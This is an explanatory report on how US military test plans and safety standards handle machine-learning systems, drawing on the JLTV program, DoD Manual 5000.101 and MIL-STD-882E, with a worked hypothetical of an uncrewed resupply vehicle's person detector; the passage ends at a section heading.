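# How military test and evaluation plans handle AI safety and maintainability requirements

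## Military testing and what machine learning changes

Test and evaluation is how a military finds out whether a system works before buying it in quantity and giving it to troops. Testers collect data, such as stopping distances or the hours a mechanic needs to change a part. Evaluators compare the data with what the buyer specified and what a mission demands. In the United States the buyer is the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War. *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the executive order behind the newer name, describes it as a secondary title. The legal name is still Department of Defense, and Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, reported that neither of the defense bills before Congress in December 2026 would change it.

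### One vehicle's path to the field

The stages are easiest to see in a system whose tests did not involve AI, so the table below shows those of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV), an armored truck that the Army and Marine Corps bought to replace part of their Humvee fleet. The table draws on *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and on *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that governs the later stages.

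| Stage | Purpose | Who runs it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor testing | Find faults in the maker's own design | The manufacturer | Often the program's developmental testers, who review the data |
| Developmental testing | Check the design against its specification before initial production | Contractors and government testers | The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |
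| Operational testing | Judge whether typical users can carry out missions under realistic conditions | An independent test agency in each military department | The operational test office |
| Live-fire testing | Attack the system with realistic weapons, or fire its weapons at realistic targets | Government test organizations | The operational test office |

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E must approve the plan and resources for any operational or live-fire test before the test begins.

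Troops drove JLTV prototypes from three companies in a limited user test, a small operational test of pre-production vehicles. The vehicles were required to average 2,400 miles between failures that would compromise a mission. According to Defense Daily's *Oshkosh JLTV Five Times More Reliable Than Lockheed*, Oshkosh's prototype averaged 7,051 miles, Lockheed Martin's 1,271 and AM General's 526. Armored Humvees averaged 2,986. The Army followed a test plan that DOT&E had approved, and it scheduled both the choice of a single maker and the decision on low-rate initial production, a first limited batch, for July 2015.

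After Oshkosh won, the next round of testing was to include 96,000 miles of driving and a winter trial in Alaska, according to DOT&E. In the cold, crews fitted tire chains and changed tires without trouble. Weapons trials revealed a safety restriction on the variant that carries anti-tank missiles. Its crews may fire only within limited zones, to protect themselves and the vehicle. Based on early reliability data, DOT&E said the truck appeared to be meeting its 2,400-mile requirement. The live-fire plan, due to start in January 2017, was to test complete vehicles against mines, improvised bombs, overhead artillery and rocket-propelled grenades.

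The rules are stricter for the full operational test. The vehicles must represent the production model, the crews must be ordinary trained users, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only in roles they would have in a real deployment. DOT&E sent its report on the JLTV to Congress in October 2018.

### Four verdicts and one decision

Such a report gives up to four judgments, which the Department of Defense instruction defines. Effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions against opposition. Suitability is how satisfactorily a military can field and sustain the system. Survivability is how well the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission, and lethality is how well a weapon can destroy or disrupt what its target needs to function.

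The official list of suitability factors includes reliability, maintainability and safety, along with availability, training, manuals and the human interface. Live-fire testers also address safety when they count crew casualties under survivability and examine damage beyond the target under lethality.

DOT&E can reach different verdicts on a system's effectiveness, survivability and suitability, as it did with the JLTV. It found three of the four variants effective. The exception was the missile carrier, which gave crews less ability to engage threats with missiles than the Humvee did and was slow and difficult to reload. DOT&E judged the trucks survivable but found every variant unsuitable, citing reliability, maintainability, training, manuals, crew situational awareness and safety. Early reliability data from developmental testing had been encouraging, so the later finding is a fair argument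 for doing both developmental and operational testing.

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle (JLTV) program went ahead despite the finding that the truck was not operationally suitable. Army Times' *The newly fielded Joint Light Tactical Vehicle is not operationally suitable* (2019) gave the planned purchase as about 49,000 vehicles for the Army and 9,000 for the Marines. A major program may not go beyond low-rate production until the operational test office has sent its report to the Secretary and the congressional defense committees, but the report need not be favorable. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), on the Department of the Air Force, describes a tidier process for aircraft, in which a system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing and one that passes goes on to operational units. The JLTV's history suggests a looser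 process, in which the official who decides on production must have the test results but may accept the risks they reveal.

These arrangements are changing. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered the operational test office to cut civilian staff and drop functions that the law does not require, and in November 2025 ordered a general reduction in test oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that auditors have since linked the staff cuts to weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the Pentagon planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, lists no replacement for the 2024 instruction, and a newer instruction under the Department of War name still cites the 2024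 one as the rule to follow. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the operational test office had removed all its public reports from its website.

### What a learned model is

Suppose an army wants an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry water and ammunition to forward units. This hypothetical resupply vehicle has to stop for people in its path, so it needs some way to tell from a camera image whether a person is ahead.

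A programmer could try to write the rules by hand. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), written for government test teams, classifies such programs as procedural AI. It describes them as "just software" for testers, so standard software tests apply.

Machine learning replaces the hand-written rules with examples. Developers gather many images, label the people in them, and run a training process that adjusts the model whenever its answer is wrong. The result is a formula, y = f(x, θ), where x is the input (the numbers that make up one camera frame), y is the output (say, a score between 0 and 1 for "person ahead"), and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers set by training. A straight line fitted to data has two parameters, each with a plain meaning. A vision model may have hundreds of millions,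 and in general nobody can explain what any one of them contributes.

The vehicle brakes when the score passes a threshold its designers choose. A lower threshold makes it stop for more people, which is safer, but also for more bushes, so it delivers less. Lowering the threshold therefore improves suitability, which includes safety, but reduces effectiveness.

Supervised learning trains a model on labeled examples and is the natural choice for detecting people. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabeled data, for instance to flag anomalies. Reinforcement learning trains a model to make a sequence of choices, using only the outcome of the whole attempt as feedback. It suits tasks such as navigation.

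Autonomy and AI are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that a machine performs a delegated task without outside control, and AI is one means of performing it. A vehicle could follow a marked track autonomously using hand-written rules instead of machine learning, and a model that picked out people in photographs for a human analyst would be AI but not autonomous. The distinction affects testing, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Testers evaluate an AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as the share of people it detects, but they have to evaluate an autonomous system in its mission, for example by whether a vehicle delivers water without hurting anyone. Designers may change their minds during development about whether to use a learned model, so the tests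 and instruments may have to change too.

### Between the test points

No test program can try every condition, so testers pick a set, measure the system under those conditions and infer what it does in between. The statistical method for choosing them is called design of experiments. Suppose the resupply vehicle's brakes slow it at a steady 5 meters per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice that figure, which gives 3.1 meters from 20 kilometers per hour and 12.3 meters from 40. Testers can tell without a test at 30 that the stopping distance from that speed lies between the two (it is 6.9 meters).

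Inferring results at untested conditions from tested ones depends on a limit to how fast the response can change. If one unit of change in the conditions never moves the result by more than some amount L, then at a distance h from a tested point the result lies within L × h of the measured value. For brakes, L is modest and known from physics. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI warns that a learned model's responses are not always smooth or bounded over ordinary inputs, so designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable it is and to miss its worst behavior. For such a model, L may be very large, and nobody knows its value or can determine it from the scatter of results at the tested points.

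Physical systems also have performance cliffs. The performance of aircraft and artillery shells changes abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication gets sharply worse as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Engineers know where these cliffs are from physics and research on human users, so they can plan tests around them. For most machine learning, no physical or empirical theory predicts where the cliffs will be. Regions of poor performance can also be scattered through the middle of the operating range, not just at the edge, where a cautious tester would look first. The guidebook therefore recommends characterizing average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods for each.

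Ordinary software can also fail on exactly one input because of a single wrong character in the code, so software testers have never been able to assume, as brake testers can, that similar inputs will give similar results. They can, however, read the code to find the branch where behavior changes, which is mostly not possible with a learned model.

The guidebook lists five recurring challenges: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, the complexity and opacity of some models, the high dimensionality of parameter spaces, and a complex dependence on training data. It presents these as the testing community's current consensus, without experiments showing how common or severe each one is, and much of the wording is hedged ("some" models are brittle, "many" techniques are sensitive). Testers have to find out how badly these problems affect a given model.

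Unpredictability here means that errors do not follow a known statistical distribution and do not grow gradually as the system nears the edge of some safe region. Testers therefore cannot use past near misses to predict how bad the next error will be.

Brittleness is sensitivity to small changes in input. On the resupply vehicle, a brittle model might detect a walking soldier in one frame and miss the soldier in the next, when a shadow has shifted slightly. Brittleness also makes failures hard to reproduce. The test team can put the same soldier in the same place at the same hour and still not get the same pixels, so a failure seen one day may not appear the next, even though nobody has fixed it.

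Such a failure is hard to diagnose because the model is opaque. A mechanic can find a cracked brake line, but an engineer has no comparable part to inspect among hundreds of millions of parameters, and cannot easily tell whether the model has trouble with that particular shadow or with shadows in general.

Suppose that ten dimensions matter (light, dust, clothing, posture and so on) and that testers try only three settings of each. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, which at ten minutes a run would take over 400 days of nonstop driving. The model's own input has far more dimensions, since a color frame of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers. Testers of conventional systems also face many combinations, but they test a small fraction and interpolate the rest, which is less reliable for machine learning models because they are brittle.

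Testers also need to examine the training data as well as the vehicle, and check how well the data matches the places where the army plans to send the vehicle. A model trained on pictures of people standing in desert daylight may do well on every test in the desert and miss a soldier lying in snow. The National Academies treat it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions not covered by their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Their example is a model that mislabels an object because that type of object was absent from its training data, an error that matters much more when the label feeds a targeting decision.

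The same dependence causes problems for the sequence of test stages that the JLTV went through. That sequence works best when a system stays the same after operational testing. A fielded model needs retraining as conditions change, and retraining changes its parameters, so the earlier results apply to a model no longer in use. The National Academies concluded that the sharp division between developmental and operational testing, which had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years, does not work for AI. The Pentagon has so far kept the stages and added to them. Its 2024 instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, and a companion manual, Department of Defense (2024), gives the procedures for their operational and live-fire tests. The manual's number is 5000.101, although the instruction cites it as 5000.97.

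## What the test plan must contain

A US military program sets out all its testing in one document, which the Department of Defense calls a test and evaluation master plan or, for some programs, a test and evaluation strategy. The department's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) gives the general rules for these documents, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds eleven items when the system contains a learned model.

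The AI manual binds the military's own organizations, not their suppliers. The operational test office can approve exceptions for programs on its oversight list. The manual focuses on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. It therefore covers the resupply vehicle's person detector but would not cover a route planner trained by reinforcement learning.

The Department of Defense had not amended or replaced the manual by February 2026, according to its official list, *DoD Manuals & Publications*. Its separate list of instructions, with entries up to late August 2026, shows the parent instruction unchanged too.

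The Pentagon also planned a new instruction for developmental testing, labeled "Future 5000.DT" on a briefing slide from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center for cybersecurity and information systems. In December 2025 GAO reported that the research and engineering office had drafted revisions to its developmental testing policy, including a provision that would involve the program's test team in writing the requirements, the acquisition strategy and the contract. No such instruction appears in the August 2026 list, which still includes the 2020 general testing instruction, 5000.89. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual issued in February, cites the 2020 instruction as its authority. Developmental testers of AI therefore rely on a nonbinding guidebook, while operational testers have a binding manual written for AI.

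### The eleven items

The manual gives the items as a plain list. The grouping below, and the judgment of what each item bears on, are interpretation.

| Purpose | What the plan must include | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how much to test | The results of two risk assessments, one on the level of testing and one on the mission | Safety |
| Describing data and models | Data cards | Both |
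| | The process for building and maintaining the test and independent test datasets | Both |
| | Model cards | Both |
| Measuring performance | Metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and how testers will tailor others to the mission | Safety |
| | Simulations, with a strategy for validating them, including for rare and dangerous conditions | Safety |
| | A strategy for evaluating people and machine as a team | Safety |
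| Safety and ethics | A strategy for evaluating system safety in critical AI functions | Safety |
| | Evidence of alignment with the Pentagon's AI ethical principles | Safety |
| After fielding | The metrics that testers will need to re-evaluate in service | Upkeep |
| | A plan for monitoring changes that may call for more testing | Both |

Only one item mentions safety by name, in a single sentence that sets no numerical limit and names no risk standard. Elsewhere, the Department of Defense manual gives an example of system safety: minimizing accidents, mistakes or misuse that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems". That wording doesn't cover a villager who crosses the resupply vehicle's path. A program may go beyond the example, but a plan that copied it would leave out some of the people most at risk.

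The upkeep items concern when to test again. None requires the plan to address how long engineers need to diagnose a fault in the model, retrain it and return the vehicle to service, although maintainability is part of suitability. The manual separately requires a maintenance strategy from the program manager, but the test plan doesn't have to include it.

The ethics item covers five principles: AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability is the easiest to test because it includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For the other four, the manual refers programs to a toolkit from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the CDAO still oversees the responsible-AI effort but has workforce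 and collaboration problems. Programs may therefore get less help with the ethics item than the manual's drafters assumed.

Under the master plan, testers write a detailed plan for each operational or live-fire test. Each plan must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and whether they train them during the test. If a developer retrains a person detector halfway through a 200-run test, the testers have only 100 runs on each version, so the results for each are less certain than 200 runs would suggest.

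### Four datasets and who may see them

The manual distinguishes four datasets.

| Dataset | Use | Developers see it? | Testers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Validation | Comparing versions and choosing hyperparameters, the settings that control training | Yes | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model's capabilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
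| Independent test | Judging operational performance on cases new to the model | No | Yes |

Developers need a validation set because a model can do well on its training images by fitting their peculiarities. But the validation score is also too high once developers have used it to make a choice. Suppose they train 20 versions of the person detector, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and score them all on the same 1,000 validation images. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3% on average. Developers who pick that version and report its validation score will give an error rate of 3.7%, when the true rate is 5%.

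Any dataset, including the shared test set, becomes less useful as a test if developers keep tuning against it. The shared set lets developers and testers check that they get the same result from the same model, but only the independent set can show how the model handles cases its developers did not prepare for. The manual calls for an independent set that follows existing military planning scenarios, contains some spurious or erroneous inputs, and mixes examples like the training data with examples unlike it. Testers should also enlarge this set over time, because images the model fails on are no longer independent once testers return them to the developer for retraining.

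The independent set formally counts as independent if it has "no common instance" with the other three. This condition is weak for video because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different instances but almost the same picture. A program could put one in training and the other in the independent set, meet the condition and learn very little from the test. For the resupply vehicle, the plan should separate the sets by place and day rather than by frame.

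The manual is also unclear about which test datasets developers may see. One paragraph provides for sharing test datasets between developers and testers, but a later one requires the test organizations to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The later paragraph probably means only the independent sets, but a contractor might read it differently, so it helps for a plan to name each dataset and list who may open it.

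A "trusted agent" helps develop and maintain the test data. The program manager establishes this role with the operational and live-fire test organizations. Those organizations then work with the agent to choose and reserve data that the developer did not train on. The manual does not define the trusted agent, specify who may serve as one, or bar someone who works for the developer. Program managers want their programs to pass, so the plan should record whom the agent works for and who pays the agent.

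### Cards, data checks and access

A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labeled it, what it is for, and which decisions about it affect the model. A model card briefly documents the trained model's intended uses and its measured performance under various conditions. For example, if the data card for the resupply vehicle shows that labelers skipped anyone more than half hidden behind a bush, then training has taught the model to treat those people as background. A tester who reads the card knows to stage that case first.

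The manual is inconsistent about whether the cards are compulsory. They are on the list of things the plan must include, but another paragraph has the program manager develop them "as necessary". Test organizations that insist on the cards have the stronger argument, since the list is explicit.

The manual requires programs to document how they prepared each dataset, its quality, limitations and suitability for the purpose, and how they will keep obtaining new data. The operational testers must also define what makes test data sufficient. Suggested measures include how much the test data differs from the training data and whether it contains the combinations of features that occur in the field. For example, a dataset may include plenty of snow and plenty of people lying down, but nobody lying in snow.

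Counting combinations is practical if testers consider only two dimensions at a time. The ten dimensions with three settings each, which made 59,049 full combinations, form 45 pairs with nine combinations apiece, or 405 in all. An evaluator can check how many of the 405 appear in the independent set and order more filming to fill the gaps. Covering all 405 could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The manual gives these measures as examples and sets no minimum for either.

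Testers can do none of this without the developer's data, and since the manual does not bind companies, the contract has to. Test organizations are to work with the program manager on contract terms that give them access to:

- the training and validation datasets;
- the models, including their architecture and trained parameters;
- the training methods, including the choice of hyperparameters;
- the developer's computing environment and version records;
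- the documents that support claims about safety, software, hardware and mission performance;
- software emulations and interface documents, which testers need to connect the system to a simulation.

Testers must have detailed enough access to evaluate the developer's performance results. The program manager must make sure that the test organizations get the training data, its metadata and the model's technical specifications. A company that has already won the contract has little reason to hand over parameters it regards as trade secrets, or will charge for them. This is a good argument for the draft provision that would bring testers in before the contract is signed.

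### Four levels of testing

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI summarizes the CDAO's test frameworks for developmental testers. The frameworks divide testing into four levels: the model, human-system integration, system integration and operational testing. Each level can expose faults that the others miss.

On the resupply vehicle, model testing means running the detector on stored images and counting its errors, which might show that the detector often misses people lying down. Human-system integration testing covers the people who work with the vehicle, and might show that a remote supervisor, after dozens of needless stops, has started pressing "proceed" without looking.

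System integration testing combines the model with the real camera, computer and brakes. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the manual tells testers to consider the effects, because the compressed version may produce different outputs. At 20 kilometers per hour the vehicle covers 5.6 meters each second, so a half-second lag between image and braking adds 2.8 meters to a stopping distance of 3.1 meters. Because of that lag, the vehicle could hit someone even if its model scored perfectly on stored images. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the vehicle on a realistic resupply run, where mud may cover the lens and no company staff are present to clean it.

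The manual gives priority to testing the assembled system. It introduces its list of tests for the model alone with "may include", but its list for the model as part of the system with "must include". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance, which is a reason to prioritize system tests. It advises program offices to work out the metrics with testers and operators early and keep revising them.

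### From a mission need to a testable requirement

A mission need, such as "warn troops of a chemical attack", is usually too vague to test. Someone has to turn it into numbers, and it is easy to choose the wrong ones, as a hypothetical chemical detector shows.

Suppose that one air sample in 10,000 comes from a real attack, and that the detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of clean samples. In 10,000 samples, it will raise on average about 1 true alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

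The three metrics named in the manual give very different impressions of this detector:

- **Accuracy**, the share of all answers that are right, is 99%.
- **Recall**, the share of real attacks that it catches, is also 99%.
- **Precision**, the share of alarms that are real, is about 1%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these metrics here. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, because it would be wrong only on the one sample in 10,000 that should trigger an alarm.

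Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so it can mislead. If testers use 500 attack samples and 500 clean ones, the same detector gives 495 true alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 99%. That figure is correct for the test set but doesn't show how precise the detector will be in the field. A plan that reports precision therefore has to state the assumed rate of attacks in the field.

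It helps to base the requirement on how many false alarms troops will tolerate. A detector that samples the air once a minute takes about 10,000 samples a week. At a 1% false-alarm rate, troops would have to put on masks for some 14 false alarms a day, and they would soon stop doing so. If commanders will accept one false alarm a week, the rate must fall to about 0.01%. With one attack a week, roughly half of all alarms would then be real. Testers can check that limit by running ten detectors in clean air for a month, which provides about 43 weeks of data.

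The Department of Defense guidebook on AI asks testers to make sure that a requirement is testable in principle and that someone could carry out the necessary test program. The official process that brings requirements to a program has since changed, but the arithmetic is the same. According to the Defense Acquisition University, a Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the previous system, JCIDS, in January 2026.

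### The resupply vehicle's plan

The need is to get water and ammunition to forward units without drivers and without hurting anyone on the way. A first specification might cover travel on unpaved roads and tracks, by day or night, at up to 20 kilometers per hour. Under those conditions, it would allow the vehicle at most one failure to stop for a person in its path per 1,000 encounters, and at most one needless stop every 10 kilometers.

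The second limit is needed because a vehicle that never moved would meet the first. The word "encounter" also needs a definition. No vehicle can stop for someone who steps out one meter ahead, so the specification counts only people who are in the path and visible from at least 10 meters away. They may be standing, walking, crouching or lying down, and need not be soldiers.

These limits apply to the vehicle, and testers cannot simply convert them into limits on the model. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second. From 10 meters away, at full speed, the vehicle has about 1.2 seconds, or 12 frames, before it must brake. If the model missed a person in 10% of frames, independently each time, it would miss all 12 about once in a trillion encounters. But if the model misses a soldier in one frame because of a shadow, the soldier is still in shadow in the next. If the misses always came together,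 the vehicle would fail in one encounter out of ten. The actual failure rate lies between these two figures, and testers can find it only by staging whole encounters.

The limit on needless stops is stricter. A 10-kilometer trip at full speed takes half an hour, or 18,000 frames. If a single false detection triggers the brakes, the model may make only one in those 18,000 frames. A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would stop the vehicle about every ten seconds, even though it would look respectable on a model card.

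With the specification settled, the program can draft its entries for the plan.

| Purpose | Draft entries for the resupply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Deciding how much to test | Striking a person is the gravest risk, so stopping for people gets the largest share of test time. Late delivery comes second. |
| Describing data and models | The data card lists cameras, places, seasons, labeling rules and known gaps, such as few people lying in snow. The army films the independent test set at two sites that the developer has never used, and a trusted agent outside the company keeps it. The model card reports results by posture, light and distance. |
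| Measuring performance | Testers record failures to stop per 1,000 encounters, needless stops per 10 kilometers, and the delay from image to braking. They use dummies and simulation for encounters too dangerous to stage with people, and check the simulation against track results. They also measure how quickly a remote supervisor notices a fault. |
| Safety and ethics | The safety evaluation covers bystanders as well as troops. A supervisor can stop the vehicle by a command that does not depend on the vision model. |
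| After fielding | Testers measure both limits again after any retraining, change of camera or move to a new region. The unit logs needless stops and near misses, and the program reviews them every month. |

The figure of one in 1,000 is a placeholder, and a rather lax one. If an army runs 50 vehicles and each meets 20 people a day, the fleet has 1,000 encounters daily. Vehicles that barely met the specification would fail to stop for about one person a day, though some of those people would jump clear. Someone with the authority to accept that risk has to decide whether it is low enough before the program signs a contract containing the figure.

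## Risk-management frameworks for safety

In the US military, the size of the risk determines who has that authority. Safety engineers in the Department of Defense (DoD) grade risks with *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a DoD standard for finding and reducing hazards in a system. It contains nothing on machine learning, but programs with learned models still use it. The other frameworks deal with AI in general, computer security, the amount of testing, or ethics.

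### Grading the hazard

The process starts with a description of the system, its users and its intended use, along with accident records from similar systems. Engineers list the hazards, give each possible mishap a severity and a probability, choose ways to reduce the risk and check that they work. An official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A tracking record, open to both the government and the contractor, lists every hazard, the measures taken and the signed acceptances.

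| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in the hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one workday | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no workdays | Under $100,000 |

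Meeting either criterion is enough. The standard also has a third scale for environmental damage. Engineers must consider harm to the public, so harm to a villager in the resupply vehicle's path counts under the standard, unlike in the AI test manual's example of system safety.

Severity and probability together give the risk level.

| Probability | Over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
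|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | Will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | So unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

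The resupply vehicle's failure to stop is Catastrophic because hitting a person can kill them. At one failure per 1,000 encounters and 20 encounters a day, each vehicle fails to stop about once every 50 days. If one failure in ten is fatal, because most people jump clear, each vehicle will kill someone about every 500 days, or three or four people over a five-year life. That frequency makes the mishap Probable and the risk High.

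An appendix to the standard suggests numbers for the probability levels. Remote, for example, runs from one in a million to one in a thousand. But the program chooses the denominator, which may be the life of one item, miles driven, years of service or something else. The same vehicle has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone per encounter, which counts as Remote, so the risk drops to Serious although nobody has made the vehicle safer. The vehicle would rate as Remote over its whole life of about 36,500 encounters only if it failed to stop no more than about once in 3.7 million encounters. The standard requires programs to document their numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which denominator they picked.

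The choice also affects who can accept the risk. Under the department's engineering instruction, DoD (2020), a program manager may accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who supervises a group of programs, and High risks go to the military department's acquisition chief. A user representative of the same rank as the deciding official must agree to any Serious or High risk. If the vehicle's program counted per encounter, the decision would therefore no longer go to the Army's acquisition chief.

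An official must accept a known risk before the program exposes anyone, including test crews, to it. The government keeps a record of the system configuration on which each acceptance was based. Retraining a person detector creates a new configuration, so on a strict reading someone has to review the risk each time.

The standard ranks the ways to reduce risk from best to worst: eliminate the hazard, change the design, add safety devices, add warnings, and rely on signs, procedures, training or protective gear. Halving the vehicle's top speed to 10 kilometers per hour is a design change, and shortens the stopping distance from 3.1 to 0.8 meters. A laser scanner that cuts the power is a safety device, a horn is a warning, and an order to keep clear is a procedure. For hazards that can kill, programs should avoid relying only on measures in the last category.

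### Software control and level of rigor

For software, the standard has engineers combine severity with the degree of control the software has, rather than rely on severity and probability alone, because they have no historical data from which to estimate how often a single software function will fail. This gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most critical.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
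|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of safe outside intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a separate controller must complete, or supplies critical information, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
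| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the depth of analysis and testing. At index 1 the program must analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

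When the resupply vehicle is 10 meters from a person and moving at full speed, it has about 1.2 seconds before it must brake. In that time, a remote supervisor would have to see the person on a delayed video feed, realize that the vehicle was not slowing and send a command. The supervisor is therefore unlikely to be a reliable safeguard, which puts the person detector in category 1. Because a failure can also kill, its index is 1.

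If the program skips any required work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk.

### Where a learned model breaks the method

Code analysis is the hardest of these tasks to apply to a learned model. The program that runs a vision model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a reviewer could find every line correct without learning whether the vehicle will stop for a crouching soldier. The standard's definition of software includes data, so the model's parameters arguably need analysis too, but there may be hundreds of millions of them.

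Requirements are also hard to trace in a machine-learned model. Safety engineers normally trace each requirement through the design to the code that carries it out and the test that checks it. "Apply full braking within a tenth of a second of a stop signal" might trace to a dozen lines of code, but "detect a person lying in snow" doesn't trace to any particular line or parameter. Engineers can instead trace it to training images of people lying in snow and to test results on similar images. These links are useful, but training on the images doesn't guarantee that the model has learned to detect people lying in snow.

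A model's errors are easier to measure in one respect than those of conventional software, because testers can run the detector on thousands of labeled images and count its mistakes. This weakens the standard's argument against using failure probabilities. But the measured error rate applies only to conditions like those in the images, and clustered errors make it a poor guide to how often the vehicle will fail to stop.

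Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, concluded that code review is impractical for learned functions and proposed giving those functions less autonomy. Their example is a hypothetical package-delivery robot that uses machine learning to recognize its customer. An operator can confirm the recipient visually, take over the steering, abort the delivery or switch from the learned method to a traditional one. They argue that involving a person makes the function less critical, so it no longer needs a code check.

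For hazards that can kill, a design change removes the code analysis only if it moves the software to category 3. The index is 1 in both category 1 and category 2, so adding a supervisor with a stop button or a single laser scanner would not be enough. One way to reach category 3 might be to require two independent sensors to each confirm a clear path before a separate controller releases power to the wheels. The vehicle would probably be safer, but it would also stop for bushes more often.

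Programs may also get approval for a tailored version of the tables. Green (2023) reports in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that Nagy has drafted 14 level-of-rigor tasks for AI, from requirements to testing. Each task gives developers questions to answer about the AI function. Answering them is more practical than reading the model's parameters, but it does not show that the model is safe.

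### A revision that has taken years

The Air Force, which maintains the standard, drafted a successor called MIL-STD-882F in January 2021. According to Green, the draft's cover letter called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on AI and machine learning. The drafters planned to include an AI criticality index but had not finished it.

The Pentagon then set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise the standard or replace it with a commercial one. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one too, partly because it lacked a mandatory risk matrix and contractually binding language. In September 2023 the department issued Change 1 to the existing edition, which added civilian harm to the requirements that programs must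 identify. The other changes were minor.

DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group's technical experts had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. If the group recommended keeping the standard and the Pentagon's standardization council agreed, the Air Force would publish edition F in increments and then plan edition G. Edition E was still in use in May 2026, when the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) referred to it in safety rules for a test complex.

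Several supplements fill part of the gap:

- Safety precepts for unmanned systems, DoD (2023), include sections on managing machine learning and on setting bounds for autonomous functions.
- The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises aircraft programs on how to tailor their airworthiness criteria.
- The Army's Aviation and Missile Command is revising its software safety regulation to cover AI, including the criteria for severity, control and level of rigor, according to Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*.

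Two of the three come from aviation organizations, so a ground vehicle program has less to draw on. Mutuel, who works in the command's safety office, thought the Army's current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers leaves a fuller discussion of safety engineering to future editions, as the department expands its policies and standards.

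### Two frameworks with nearly the same name

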